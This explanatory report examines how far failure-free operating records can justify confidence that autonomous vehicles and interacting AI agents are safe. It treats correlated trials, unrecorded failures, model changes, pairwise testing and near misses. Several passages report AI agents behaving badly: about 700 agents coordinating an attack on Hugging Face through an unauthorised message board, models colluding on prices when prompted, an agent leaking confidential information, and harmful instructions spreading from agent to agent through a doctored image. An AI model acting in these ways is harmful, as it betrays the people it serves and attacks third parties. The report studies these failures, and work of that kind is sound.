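If the prior isn't strong enough to justify full deployment, it may still justify a small trial. A trial without failures then supports a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this bootstrapping confidence, and they calculate how fast deployment can expand.

In one example, a company is 80% confident in its self-driving cars and accepts a 10% chance of an accident during the next stage of testing. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the cars can then drive about three times as much in that stage as they have already driven safely. The company can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The calculation treats the 80% as confidence that the cars have no relevant fault, which is a reasonable approximation only for a short early trial.

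A growing fleet uses up the permitted operation quickly. Suppose a company runs five vehicles in a restricted site such as a mine, with 92% prior confidence that they have no relevant fault. After two clean years, it can be 95% confident of ten more years without an accident if it keeps the same five vehicles. If it instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, it can be 95% confident of only the next ten months. That period lengthens again as the larger fleet builds up its own clean record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises more recent work that extends these methods to vehicles that change between stages.

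*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk about self-driving vehicles, objects that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk. The objection covers arguments that start from a belief that the vehicle is "probably perfect", as well as those based only on miles driven. The talk proposes expanding deployment according to the strength of the safety case, the whole argument that the vehicle is safe, instead of its test record.

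Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini agree that their method can't create evidence "out of thin air". Strigini wrote in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that how confident people can be after safe operation depends heavily on how confident they can be before it. The two sides differ mainly over whether that initial confidence is ever good enough to justify putting the public at risk.

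Even if it is, going slowly doesn't make a faulty system less likely to fail eventually. If the company starts out 80% confident that its cars have no fault, there may be a 20% chance that they do, however many stages it uses. Small stages only make it likely that the first accident happens while few cars are on the road. That doesn't help with a system whose first failure is a regional blackout.

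A small market trial might also be unable to produce a blackout. If agents supplied only 5% of the region's power, the other generators could probably cover the loss if the agents all withdrew at once. A year without a blackout at that scale would then include no exposure to the risk, so it couldn't justify raising the agents' share to 80%.

The operators could still expand safely as long as reserve generators outside the agents' control could replace everything the agents supply. To expand further, they would need confidence that the agents won't all withdraw together. The trial could support that confidence only if it had exposed the agents to the conditions that might make them withdraw together.

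## When does recorded experience count for less than its length?

Most operating records have, to a lesser degree, the same weakness as a market trial that never puts the agents under stress. The rule-of-three bound, 3/n, assumes that the n trials are independent, that somebody would have noticed any failure, that the trials resemble future use, and that the system stays the same. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the record counts as fewer than n trials.

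### Trades that succeed or fail together

In a year without failures, the invented electricity market completes 365 million trades. If the trades were independent, the chance that a given trade is part of a failure would be below 1 in 122 million. But trades in the same hour share the same weather, prices and power lines. Suppose N trades fall into G separate situations, and the trades in each situation either all succeed or all fail. The record then contains only G trials, so the bound rises from 3/N to 3/G.

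| What succeeds or fails as a whole | Trials in a clean year | Upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A single trade | 365 million | 1 in 122 million |
| An hour of trading | 8,760 | 1 in 2,920 |
| A day | 365 | 1 in 122 |
| A week of similar weather | 52 | 1 in 17 |

A record without failures can't show whether failures come in groups, so the operators have to use what they know about how the market works to judge which row is right.

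Trades may also be only partly correlated. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect. Suppose each situation contains m trades, and the failures of any two trades in it have correlation ρ, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. The N trades are then worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and the bound becomes 3(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/N. When ρ is 1, this reduces to 3/G.

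The market has about 41,667 trades an hour, so even a correlation of 0.01 between trades in the same hour makes the denominator 418. The year's 365 million trades then count as about 874,000 independent trades, and the bound rises to 1 in 291,000. For a clean record, this correction is close to the worst case for a given ρ, and some patterns of failure with the same correlation would weaken the record less.

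*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may depend on one another. In its example of a reactor protection system, allowing for this dependence lowers the confidence that a long failure-free record can support. Under some of the assumptions in the paper, no number of failure-free tests justifies more confidence than a single one would.

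### Failures that nobody records

Suppose the true failure probability is p, but the operators notice and record only a fraction d of failures. The chance that a trial produces a recorded failure is then dp. A clean record puts a bound of 3/n on dp, so the bound on p itself is

3/(dn).

If the operators notice one failure in five, 3,000 clean trials are worth only 600, and the bound is 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

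Some interaction failures are much easier to miss than a regional blackout. If two firms' agents drift into keeping prices high together, every trade still settles and every invoice is correct. For that kind of failure, d could be close to zero, and a longer record would hardly help. Operators could estimate d by planting known errors and counting how many their monitoring catches, but the estimate would apply only to errors like the ones they planted.

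*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets a stricter condition for using these statistics. It requires evidence that the operators have recorded every failure, including any that another failure concealed.

Sometimes operators know that something failed but not what kind of failure it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* recommends calculating the confidence for every possible classification of the failures and using the lowest result. If a record contains two failures that might each be of either of two kinds, the assessor does the calculation for none, one and two failures of the first kind.

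### Crises that the record doesn't contain

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write the overall failure probability as a weighted average,

p = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …,

where each t is the share of situations of one type and each q is the chance of failure in a situation of that type. A clean record can support a low bound on p and still leave one of the q's almost unknown.

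Suppose the electricity market has run for 1,000 days without a blackout, and on k = 5 of those days prices were erratic enough to count as a crisis. The approximate upper bound on the chance of a blackout during a crisis is 3/k, or 60%, though the exact bound is 45% because the approximation is poor when k is this small. If k is zero, the record sets no bound, and the agents might cause a blackout in every crisis.

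The overall bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3% a day, holds only while crises stay as rare as they were. If they became ten times as common, they would happen on one day in 20. A 45% chance of a blackout on each of those days would average out to 2.3% a day across all days, more than seven times the overall bound.

A single new input can make a good record misleading. Ladkin and Littlewood describe programs with a maintenance mode that engineers enter through a special combination of inputs. In that mode the program stops doing its normal job. The operating history usually contains no examples of this mode, and a new customer may not know it exists. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination by accident, the program will fail, even though every other input matches the history. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the mix of inputs in future use to be identical to the recorded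 one, not just similar.

It can also be hard to know which conditions matter. In another of their examples, developers assured the assessors that they had deliberately kept a program from depending on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by making the test harder than real use. Salako and colleagues explain that if difficult situations make up a larger share of the test than of future operation, and each type of situation is otherwise realistic, the failure probability in the test should be at least as high as in use. A bound from the test is then cautious. For example, 300 realistic simulated crises without a blackout would reduce the bound on the probability of a blackout in a crisis to 1%. The argument fails if the testers are wrong about which situations are difficult,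 or if the simulated agents don't behave like the real ones.

### One model for 174 days

A record also describes one version of a system. If the system changes, a new record begins unless somebody can justify carrying the old one over. This is a severe limit for AI agents, which change often.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model's release on 23 April 2026, and developers could use it through OpenAI's programming interface (API) from the next day. Suppose OpenAI withdraws it from ChatGPT on 14 October, 174 days after the release. Suppose also that a particular system-wide event, such as most agents running on the model failing in the same hour, hasn't happened in that time. The 95% upper bound on its rate is

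3/174 per day ≈ 6 per year.

An event that happens once a year on average would have a 62% chance of not appearing in 174 days. The millions of conversations the model had each day don't change this, because the event would affect them all at once. To reduce the bound to one event a year, the same model would have to stay in use for three years.

A model can keep accumulating operating experience after it leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept it available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If GPT-5.5 also stays in the API, companies can keep running agents on it and adding to its exposure. But the operational profile changes when the ChatGPT users leave, so the later days of experience are not equivalent to the earlier ones.

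The relevant record may be shorter than 174 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reports that OpenAI changed one version of the model while it was in service. OpenAI also removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from two versions. The notice periods in the article suggest that this happened around 28 May. If the record restarted with these changes, it would be about 140 days long by 14 October, and the bound would be about 8 events a year. A readability upgrade probably has little effect on system-wide failures, but that is a judgement about the change that the earlier record cannot confirm.

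### "Proven in use"

Industrial engineers have faced this problem for decades, because they often want to reuse software that has worked well elsewhere. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, engineers can argue that such software is "proven in use". Annex D lists how much failure-free history each of the four safety levels requires. By the rule of three, 95% confidence at the strictest level requires 300,000 demands without a failure, or 3 billion hours for a system that runs continuously.

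Salako and colleagues explain that the standard accepts this history only if it comes from an identical system used under identical conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because developers were ignoring such requirements and putting their operating hours into the formula.

They give the example of a client who wants to run critical software on an existing operating system. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function, more than three times what it takes to show a rate below one in 10 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood raise several problems:

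- One trial lasts from the moment the operating system starts until it shuts down, so the 100 million hours may contain far fewer trials than they seem to.
- The input to each trial is the whole sequence of signals the system received, with their relative timing. Hardly any sequence will have occurred twice, and the client can't show that the future mix of sequences will match the past one.
- Trials may not be independent. When Linux starts, it deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers, so something from one run can affect the next.

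Some systems come close to meeting the conditions. A reactor protection system can return to the same starting state after each demand, so one demand doesn't affect the next. A program that restarts on a schedule can also qualify if assessors treat everything between two restarts as one trial.

Many AI agents keep notes or memories between tasks. If the agents in the electricity market cleared theirs every night, a day might count as one trial, but if they never did, their whole history would, strictly speaking, be a single long trial.

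### Carrying a record across a change

Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that the standard's rule is "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability but seldom does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to decide how much that record should count. Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference and adds one more belief, the assessor's confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

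In one example, a company has tested self-driving cars in City A and wants to use them in City B. It is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers in each city, and 95% confident that they are at least as safe in B as in A. It wants to be 95% confident that they are no deadlier in B than human drivers, whose death rate the example rounds to one per 100 million miles. Without using the record from A, the company would need about 76 million miles in B without a death. The formula in the paper gives these distances when the record from A counts too:

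| Miles without a death in City A | Miles without a death needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The first two rows show a useful saving. In the last row, surprisingly, a longer clean record in A weakens the case for B. Cars that only just met the company's goal would probably have killed someone in 10 billion miles, so the record suggests that the cars are safer in A than the company hoped. But the company has left a 5% chance that the cars are less safe in B than in A, and has not said how much less safe. In the worst case, that 5% belongs to cars that are almost perfect in A but slightly deadlier than human drivers in B, and evidence from A can't rule this out. To avoid the problem, the company would need a reason to believe that very safe driving in A makes dangerous driving in B unlikely.

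*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either reusing an old operating record in full or throwing it away. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

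With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84% confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 90%, as would adding about 120 clean summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. This gain depends on winter conditions being harder than summer ones, so an assessor could not use a summer record to claim the same confidence about winter.

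The car stays the same in that example, but Bishop and colleagues also consider new versions in their work on expanding a fleet in stages. They would count the old version's safe operation towards the new one if the developers could show convincingly that the change didn't make it less safe. Any error from doing so would be on the cautious side. However, they warn that repairs to machine-learning systems, like repairs to very complex conventional software, may not lower the failure rate.

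Interaction failures make it harder still to show that a change is an improvement. Suppose one firm in the electricity market updates its agent to withdraw sooner when prices look wrong. The new version protects its owner better and would look safer in any test of that agent alone. But if several firms make the same update, their agents are more likely to all withdraw at once. To keep counting the market's record from before the update, the operators would need evidence that the market as a whole is no less safe, and they can't get that by adding up improvements to individual agents.

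### Is software failure random at all?

Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that engineers shouldn't apply the statistics of hardware failure to software, because software doesn't corrode or wear out as mechanical parts do. Those statistics assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, an assumption Daniels and Tudor consider unjustified in most cases.

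One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because its run counter can't go any higher. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule of three would put its failure rate below one in about 11,700 hours, but the program is certain to fail the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each can show that any copy will last two hours.

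Littlewood and other defenders of the statistics reply that the randomness comes from the inputs. If the mix of inputs stays the same and each input is independent of the last, the chance that an input makes the program fail is constant.

Ladkin (2022) responded in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that Daniels and Tudor's examples don't meet the conditions for using the model. The program with the counter carries information from one run to the next, so its runs aren't independent. The record of the calendar program contains no leap day, so it sets no bound on the probability of failure on one. Littlewood and Strigini also published a reply, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

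Ladkin's answer defends the mathematics, but in practice the operators of the calendar program would have needed to know that leap days mattered to notice that their record lacked one. Peter Bishop (2013), who defends the statistical approach, acknowledged a similar problem in the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*. He wrote that the big uncertainty is what happens in a new environment, and he thought it was unclear whether an old record could support any claim there.

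Daniels and Tudor would rely more on formal proof and better requirements. They say that in nearly 30 years no passenger jet has been lost because software developed under the aviation guidelines DO-178B failed to carry out its requirements. This is itself an argument from a clean record, and it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were at fault. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. A joint withdrawal in the electricity market would be the same kind of failure, so proving that each agent followed its rule would not prevent the blackout.

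In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, a British defence scientist, accepts that many programs don't allow a useful estimate of their reliability, but he shows how engineers can work on the wrong problem without one. In his example, an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup fails once in 100 times and the separate part once in 100,000. Engineers who treat the program as almost perfect will spend their effort improving the separate part. But if the program fails once in 100 times, it and its backup fail together once in 10,000, which is ten times as often as the separate part fails. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could help the engineers choose better.

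The statistical approach has worked best where its conditions are easiest to meet. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* says it has been used successfully to assess the protection systems of British nuclear plants. Few records of AI agents come close to meeting those conditions, but the calculation can still help test a claim. Strigini wrote in the 2025 mailing-list discussion that it is normally wrong to assume that a system and its use stay the same. He still recommends checking what the evidence would prove if they did, because many safety claims fail even then. A claim that GPT-5.5's 174 days show system-wide failures to be rare would fail this check, because even if every condition held, the record could not rule out a system-wide failure every two months.

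## How much experience would a claim about interacting AI agents need?

Waymo took years to collect 271 million driverless miles. The hypothetical electricity market, at a million trades a day, would complete 271 million trades in nine months. Supporters of the argument from a clean record can therefore reply that AI agents interact often enough to soon provide huge samples, even for very rare failures.

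This reply is largely right for small failures. If the trades are independent, a year without failures puts an upper limit of about 8 in a billion on the chance that any one trade goes wrong, which would be strong evidence that agents rarely misread each other's prices. But the same year can only put an upper limit of three a year on the rate of regional blackouts.

### Why extra traffic doesn't help

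Suppose the market completes r trades a year and runs for t years without a blackout. Take the case most favourable to the reply, in which every trade is a separate chance to set off a blackout. The record then contains rt clean trials, so the bound for each trade is 3/(rt). With r trades a year, the bound on blackouts per year is

r × 3/(rt) = 3/t.

The traffic cancels out. A market ten times as busy has ten times as many clean trades on record, but it also has ten times as many chances of a blackout each year. To show that a system-wide catastrophe happens at most once in T years, the operators need 3/t to be no more than 1/T, so

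t = 3T.

Three years without a catastrophe would support a claim of at most one a year, but a claim of at most one a century would need 300 such years. Both figures come from the rule of three and are minimums because they assume a constant failure rate. Prior knowledge can shorten the wait, but after ten years without a catastrophe, an observer with no prior knowledge would give only even odds of another ten.

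Traffic does matter if it changes. If trading grows tenfold next year and each trade carries the same risk, the bound rises from 3 blackouts a year to 30. Running a test market at ten times its normal traffic would lower the bound, because a year of testing would contain ten years' worth of trades. But the extra traffic helps only if the trades themselves cause blackouts. If joint withdrawals happen only on cold, windless evenings, faster trading won't produce more of those evenings.

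### Twenty markets

The operators could instead combine the records of several markets. If twenty independent markets with the same blackout rate ran for four and a half years without a blackout, their combined 90 market-years would be enough to show that each has a blackout at most once in 30 years.

Whether a year in twenty markets counts as twenty years of experience depends on what could trigger a blackout. Suppose all the markets use the same agents, with the same hidden fault. If a cold evening triggers the fault and the markets are in regions with unrelated weather, each market provides separate evidence about it. Sharing the same agents also makes it more reasonable to combine the records, because the markets should then fail at similar rates. But if an overnight update to the agents triggers the fault, all twenty markets black out the next morning, so a year of operation in all of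 them counts as only one year for that kind of failure.

Markets are also not independent if problems can spread between them, for instance when one region buys power from a neighboring region during a shortage. Using different agents in each market makes a common trigger less likely, but a failure-free record in one market is then weaker evidence about the others.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that, for the most important systems, regulators might need to control whether models receive updates at the same time. If each electricity market received an update on a different date, a bad update could black out the first market before it reached the others. The twenty records would then be closer to independent.

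Staggering updates doesn't multiply the evidence about a catastrophe that affects the whole population of agents at once. There is only one such population, so each calendar year provides only one year of experience.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged messages was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 700 of them took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

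If the agents had acted independently, these numbers would show that 58% of such agents join an attack, give or take three percentage points. But the agents influenced each other, so the 700 participants are all part of one event. Another group of 1,200 might produce no attack, or one that nearly every agent joins.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in a simulated network of up to a million agents, where a single doctored image carried harmful instructions from agent to agent through routine conversation. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, reaching a million agents would take 20 steps and reaching a billion would take 30.

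### The Flash Crash

Financial markets had years of experience with automated trading before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. In 1997, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2010, the contract was trading almost around the clock.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Such an algorithm sells faster when other traders trade more. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, were among the first buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and the other short-term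 intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined.

By 2:45, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The disruption also spread to the stock market, where more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Hammond and colleagues put the US stock market's temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

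Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these contracts in the United States, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The selling algorithm had followed its instructions. Some firms' trading systems had shut down automatically, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their traders had to decide whether the prices were real, and several feared a disaster they hadn't heard about. Stopping left the market with fewer buyers, but it was a sensible way to protect each firm. The agents in the invented electricity market withdraw for the same reason.

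The behaviour of individual traders would have given little warning. Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading during the crash with the three previous days, and found that high-frequency traders' purchases and sales were still related to price changes in the same way when prices fell. A monitor that compared these traders with their own recent behaviour might have detected nothing unusual.

In *'Flash Crash'* (2017), the same economists call it "the first market crash in the era of algorithms and automated trading". If the E-mini had gone about 13 years without such a crash, the rule of three would have given an upper bound on the rate of about one every four years. If such crashes happened once every 30 years on average, there would have been a 65% chance of seeing none in that time, however many contracts were traded.

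The exchange had a safeguard that didn't depend on knowing the rate. It automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini had nearly recovered by 3:08. The crash shows that an interaction failure can follow years of automated trading. It isn't evidence of how often AI agents would fail together, because it involved human traders and conventional programs.

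### Pairs, triples and larger groups

Someone relying on the clean record could make the more modest claim that any two of the agents trade safely with each other. Showing even this takes more experience than one would expect from the total number of trades, because each pair of agents needs its own record.

Suppose agents from twenty developers trade in the electricity market. They form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million clean interactions to show that one group fails less than once in a million. If the interactions are evenly spread, the totals are:

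| Agents in each group | Number of groups | Clean interactions needed | Time at a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 570 million | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 1,140 | 3.4 billion | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 184,756 | 554 billion | 1,500 years |

The total of 570 million trades is enough if the operators approve all 190 pairs together or none of them. A single pair above the limit would have at least a 95% chance of failing during the test and blocking the approval. If the operators instead approved each pair as soon as it completed 3 million trades without a failure, and every pair were just above the limit, nine or ten would pass by luck on average. To be 95% confident of not approving any bad pair, the operators can divide the 5% risk evenly among the 190 pairs. This raises the multiplier from 3 to ln(190/0.05), or about 8.2, and the total to about 1.6 billion trades.

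Testing agents in pairs can reveal some failures well, such as the clash in the driving experiment where one model pulled over to the right and the other to the left. Other failures require more than two agents. Hammond and colleagues list network effects and destabilising dynamics among the causes of multi-agent failures. In one example of destabilising dynamics, a small change, such as adding new agents, abruptly changes how the whole system behaves.

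Suppose each of the twenty agents supplies 5% of the region's power, and the market can replace up to 10% at short notice. A blackout would then occur only if at least three agents withdrew at once, so tests of pairs would never show one, however long they ran.

When one developer replaces its model, 19 pairs and 171 groups of three need new records unless somebody can justify keeping the old ones. If all twenty developers replaced their models twice a year, at different times, renewing the bounds for pairs alone would take about 2.3 billion clean trades a year, more than six times as many trades as the market makes.

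### Pairs that hardly ever meet

Real traffic is unlikely to be evenly spread. Suppose five of the twenty agents are large and have equal shares of 90% of the market's activity, while fifteen small ones share the other 10%. If agents choose trading partners in proportion to their activity, a million trades a day would be divided like this:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Share of trades | Time for each pair to make 3 million trades |
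|---|---|---|---|
| Two large agents | 10 | 77.4% | 39 days |
| One large, one small | 75 | 21.5% | 2.9 years |
| Two small agents | 105 | 1.1% | 77 years |

More than half of the pairs account for only about 1% of the trades. After a year without failures, the market's average failure rate would look extremely low, but the upper bound on the rate for each pair of small agents would be about one in 13,000.

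The operators could pool the pairs' records and use those of pairs that interact often to support claims about pairs that rarely do. This is reasonable if all the pairs fail for similar reasons and at similar rates. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) provides evidence both for and against that assumption.

They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents used recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and represented different people or organisations. Each agent had its own private documents and tools and could reach the others only by sending messages.

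Some weaknesses appeared in every system tested. No agent in any run went back to the original source to check another agent's factual claim. If every run gave an agent a chance to check, the rule of three suggests that agents do so in fewer than about 0.12% of runs. If repeated runs of the same scenario count as one trial, the bound is about 0.6%. Either way, failing to check seems common enough to justify pooling records about it, at least for similar agents and tasks.

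Shekkizhar and colleagues found that no model colluded without being prompted. When they prompted buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every market, while others consistently refused. A record mostly of trades between models that refuse would therefore be weak evidence about models that comply.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that also found large differences between models. Groups of agents played a game repeatedly, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups using Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time, while groups using Google's Gemini often cooperated less than 60% of the time. These were older models, but the result suggests operators shouldn't assume that every model behaves like the average.

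Pooling would be better justified if every pair used the same safeguard. In the electricity market, a clearing house could check the units and prices of every trade before accepting it. Trades between large agents would then also test the safeguard that protects small ones, as long as both kinds of trade contained similar errors.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents' work was checked only when the rules of the interaction required it. In one of their auctions, the item went to the highest authorised bid under the rules, so deceptive bidders gained nothing. But a clearing house that checks individual trades might not stop sellers from colluding to keep prices high, so that safeguard wouldn't justify pooling the operators' records of collusion.

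### What experiments have measured

The amounts of experience given for the electricity market were calculated for an invented example. Researchers have measured failure rates in real groups of language-model agents, and these are much higher than one in a million.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) reported failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for six systems in which several agents worked on a shared task. The researchers examined more than 200 records of this work to find out what went wrong. A failure usually meant that the agents hadn't completed the task correctly, which is far less serious than a blackout. The agents worked as a team for one user, so the results may not apply to agents with competing interests.

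*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that a later version of the study identified 14 types of failure from 1,642 runs. That many runs is plenty for studying common failures. But even if all 1,642 had no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about one in 550. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take more than 1,800 times as many runs.

Newer models still often fail to get the best result from an interaction. In the contract negotiations run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the agents reached 175 valid agreements. For 73 of them (42%), a different agreement could have made at least one side better off without making the other worse off. If the negotiations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 34% to 49%.

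An agent can also fail in a trial that ends successfully. In one dispute over a service outage, the customer's and vendor's agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage. An operator who counted only completed settlements would have recorded the trial as free of failures.

Shekkizhar and colleagues say their results show which failures occur rather than how often to expect them. They designed the scenarios to diagnose problems, and they relied partly on automated analysis that may have missed some failures. They also ran each company's models only in software suited to those models, so they couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the software's.

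*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies problems in conversations that ended with a wrong answer. This can show which problems are common among failures, but not how often conversations fail, because the study leaves out the successful ones.

*EAIR* (2026) studies simulated business workflows. It ran each combination of model and conditions three times in its main experiments and twice in an additional one. Three runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate, and two would give 78%. Combining results across models can reveal large differences between conditions, but it can't show that a particular combination fails only once in a million runs.

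Small errors can also build up when agents pass work along a chain. Hammond and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from the rewritten versions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the decline were steady, each rewrite would remove about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so a test with only one rewrite would greatly underestimate the damage from a long chain.

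These experiments give little reason to assume that failures between agents are rare, but most of the failures they count are minor. The experiments have far too few runs to measure how often catastrophic failures happen. If none of Shekkizhar and colleagues' 2,500 runs had contained a particular kind of failure, the upper bound on its rate would still be about one in 830 runs. At that rate, a market with a million interactions a day would have about 1,200 such failures a day.

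## Can near misses or rare-event estimation replace the missing experience?

Because direct experience of catastrophic failures takes so long to collect, assessors can instead study near misses, simulations that make dangerous conditions more common, or the probabilities a language model assigns to outputs it very rarely produces. These can greatly reduce the operating experience needed, but each requires an assumption that connects what the assessor observed to the catastrophe.

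### Near misses

A precursor is a milder, more frequent event that assessors use to estimate how often a catastrophe would occur. In the invented electricity market, a natural precursor of a blackout is a partial withdrawal, in which several agents stop trading at once but the others cover the shortfall. Suppose the market runs for 1,500 days without a blackout and has a partial withdrawal on 50 of them.

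The operators could split the risk of a blackout into two factors: how often partial withdrawals happen and what share of them become blackouts. They estimate the first as 50/1,500, or one day in 30. None of the 50 became a blackout, so the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the second. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% a day. But the operators would get the same bound from the 1,500 clean days alone, because 3/1,500 is also 0.2%. For k near misses in n days,

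(k/n) × (3/k) = 3/n.

The number of near misses cancels out, so counting a milder precursor wouldn't help either. If the operators had counted 500 smaller disturbances, they would have multiplied the frequency of those disturbances, one day in 3, by 0.6% and got 0.2% again.

Before the crash in 2000, Concorde's fleet had 57 tyre failures in 84,000 flights, and none destroyed an aircraft. Multiplying the rate of tyre failures (57/84,000) by the upper bound on the fraction that would destroy an aircraft (3/57) gives a bound of one loss in 28,000 flights, the same as the bound from 84,000 flights without a loss. Engineers learned from the tyre failures what to strengthen, but couldn't learn how often a burst tyre would be fatal.

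Near misses lower the limit only if the operators know from other evidence what share of them turn catastrophic. Suppose engineers can show from the power grid's design that at most one partial withdrawal in 1,000 causes a blackout. The estimated limit then falls to one blackout in 30,000 days, or about 82 years. Without the engineers' figure, the operators would need 90,000 clean days instead of 1,500 to reach the same limit.

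Estimating that figure from the market's own record would be no faster. It takes 3,000 partial withdrawals without a blackout to show that fewer than one in 1,000 causes one. With one partial withdrawal every 30 days, that would again take 90,000 days.

The calculation also assumes that every blackout starts as a partial withdrawal. A faulty update that stopped every agent at the same moment would cause a blackout without any near miss beforehand.

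### Crashes as a substitute for deaths

The link between minor and major failures is better established in road safety. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, published soon after RAND's estimate, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. From RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

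RAND's exact figure is 1.6 million miles without a reported crash. By its benchmarks, American drivers have one death for every 174 reported crashes. If the same ratio holds for driverless cars, an upper bound on their crash rate also gives an upper bound on their death rate, and a test that counts crashes needs only 1/174 as much driving as one that counts deaths.

In a reply to Bishop, Thomas (2016) added the requirement that the cars face the same range of conditions as human drivers, with the same frequency. A fleet that avoided fast roads would probably have fewer deaths per crash, so that ratio would be misleading if the fleet later started using fast roads.

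The ratio can also change with the driver. According to Waymo's figures, about one in 61 of its injury crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with one in 18 for human drivers. That difference favours Waymo, but a car that rarely crashed and didn't brake before impact could have a low crash rate and an unusually high proportion of fatal crashes.

No established ratio links minor failures between AI agents to catastrophic ones. In the electricity market, whether a partial withdrawal becomes a blackout depends on how the remaining agents respond, which is what the operators are trying to assess. An update to the agents could change the ratio overnight. Reserve generators outside the agents' control would be closer to a seat belt, which works the same way whoever is driving, because engineers could measure how large a shortfall the generators cover without predicting what the agents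 will do.

### Making rare conditions common

A simulator can produce crises much more often than they happen in reality. Importance sampling uses this to estimate a low failure rate. It makes the dangerous conditions common, counts the failures, and then reduces each failure's weight to correct for the increased frequency of those conditions.

Suppose one day in 10,000 is a crisis in the electricity market, and the agents cause a blackout on one crisis day in ten. The true rate is then one blackout in 100,000 days, so an ordinary simulation of 10,000 days would have a 90% chance of showing no blackouts.

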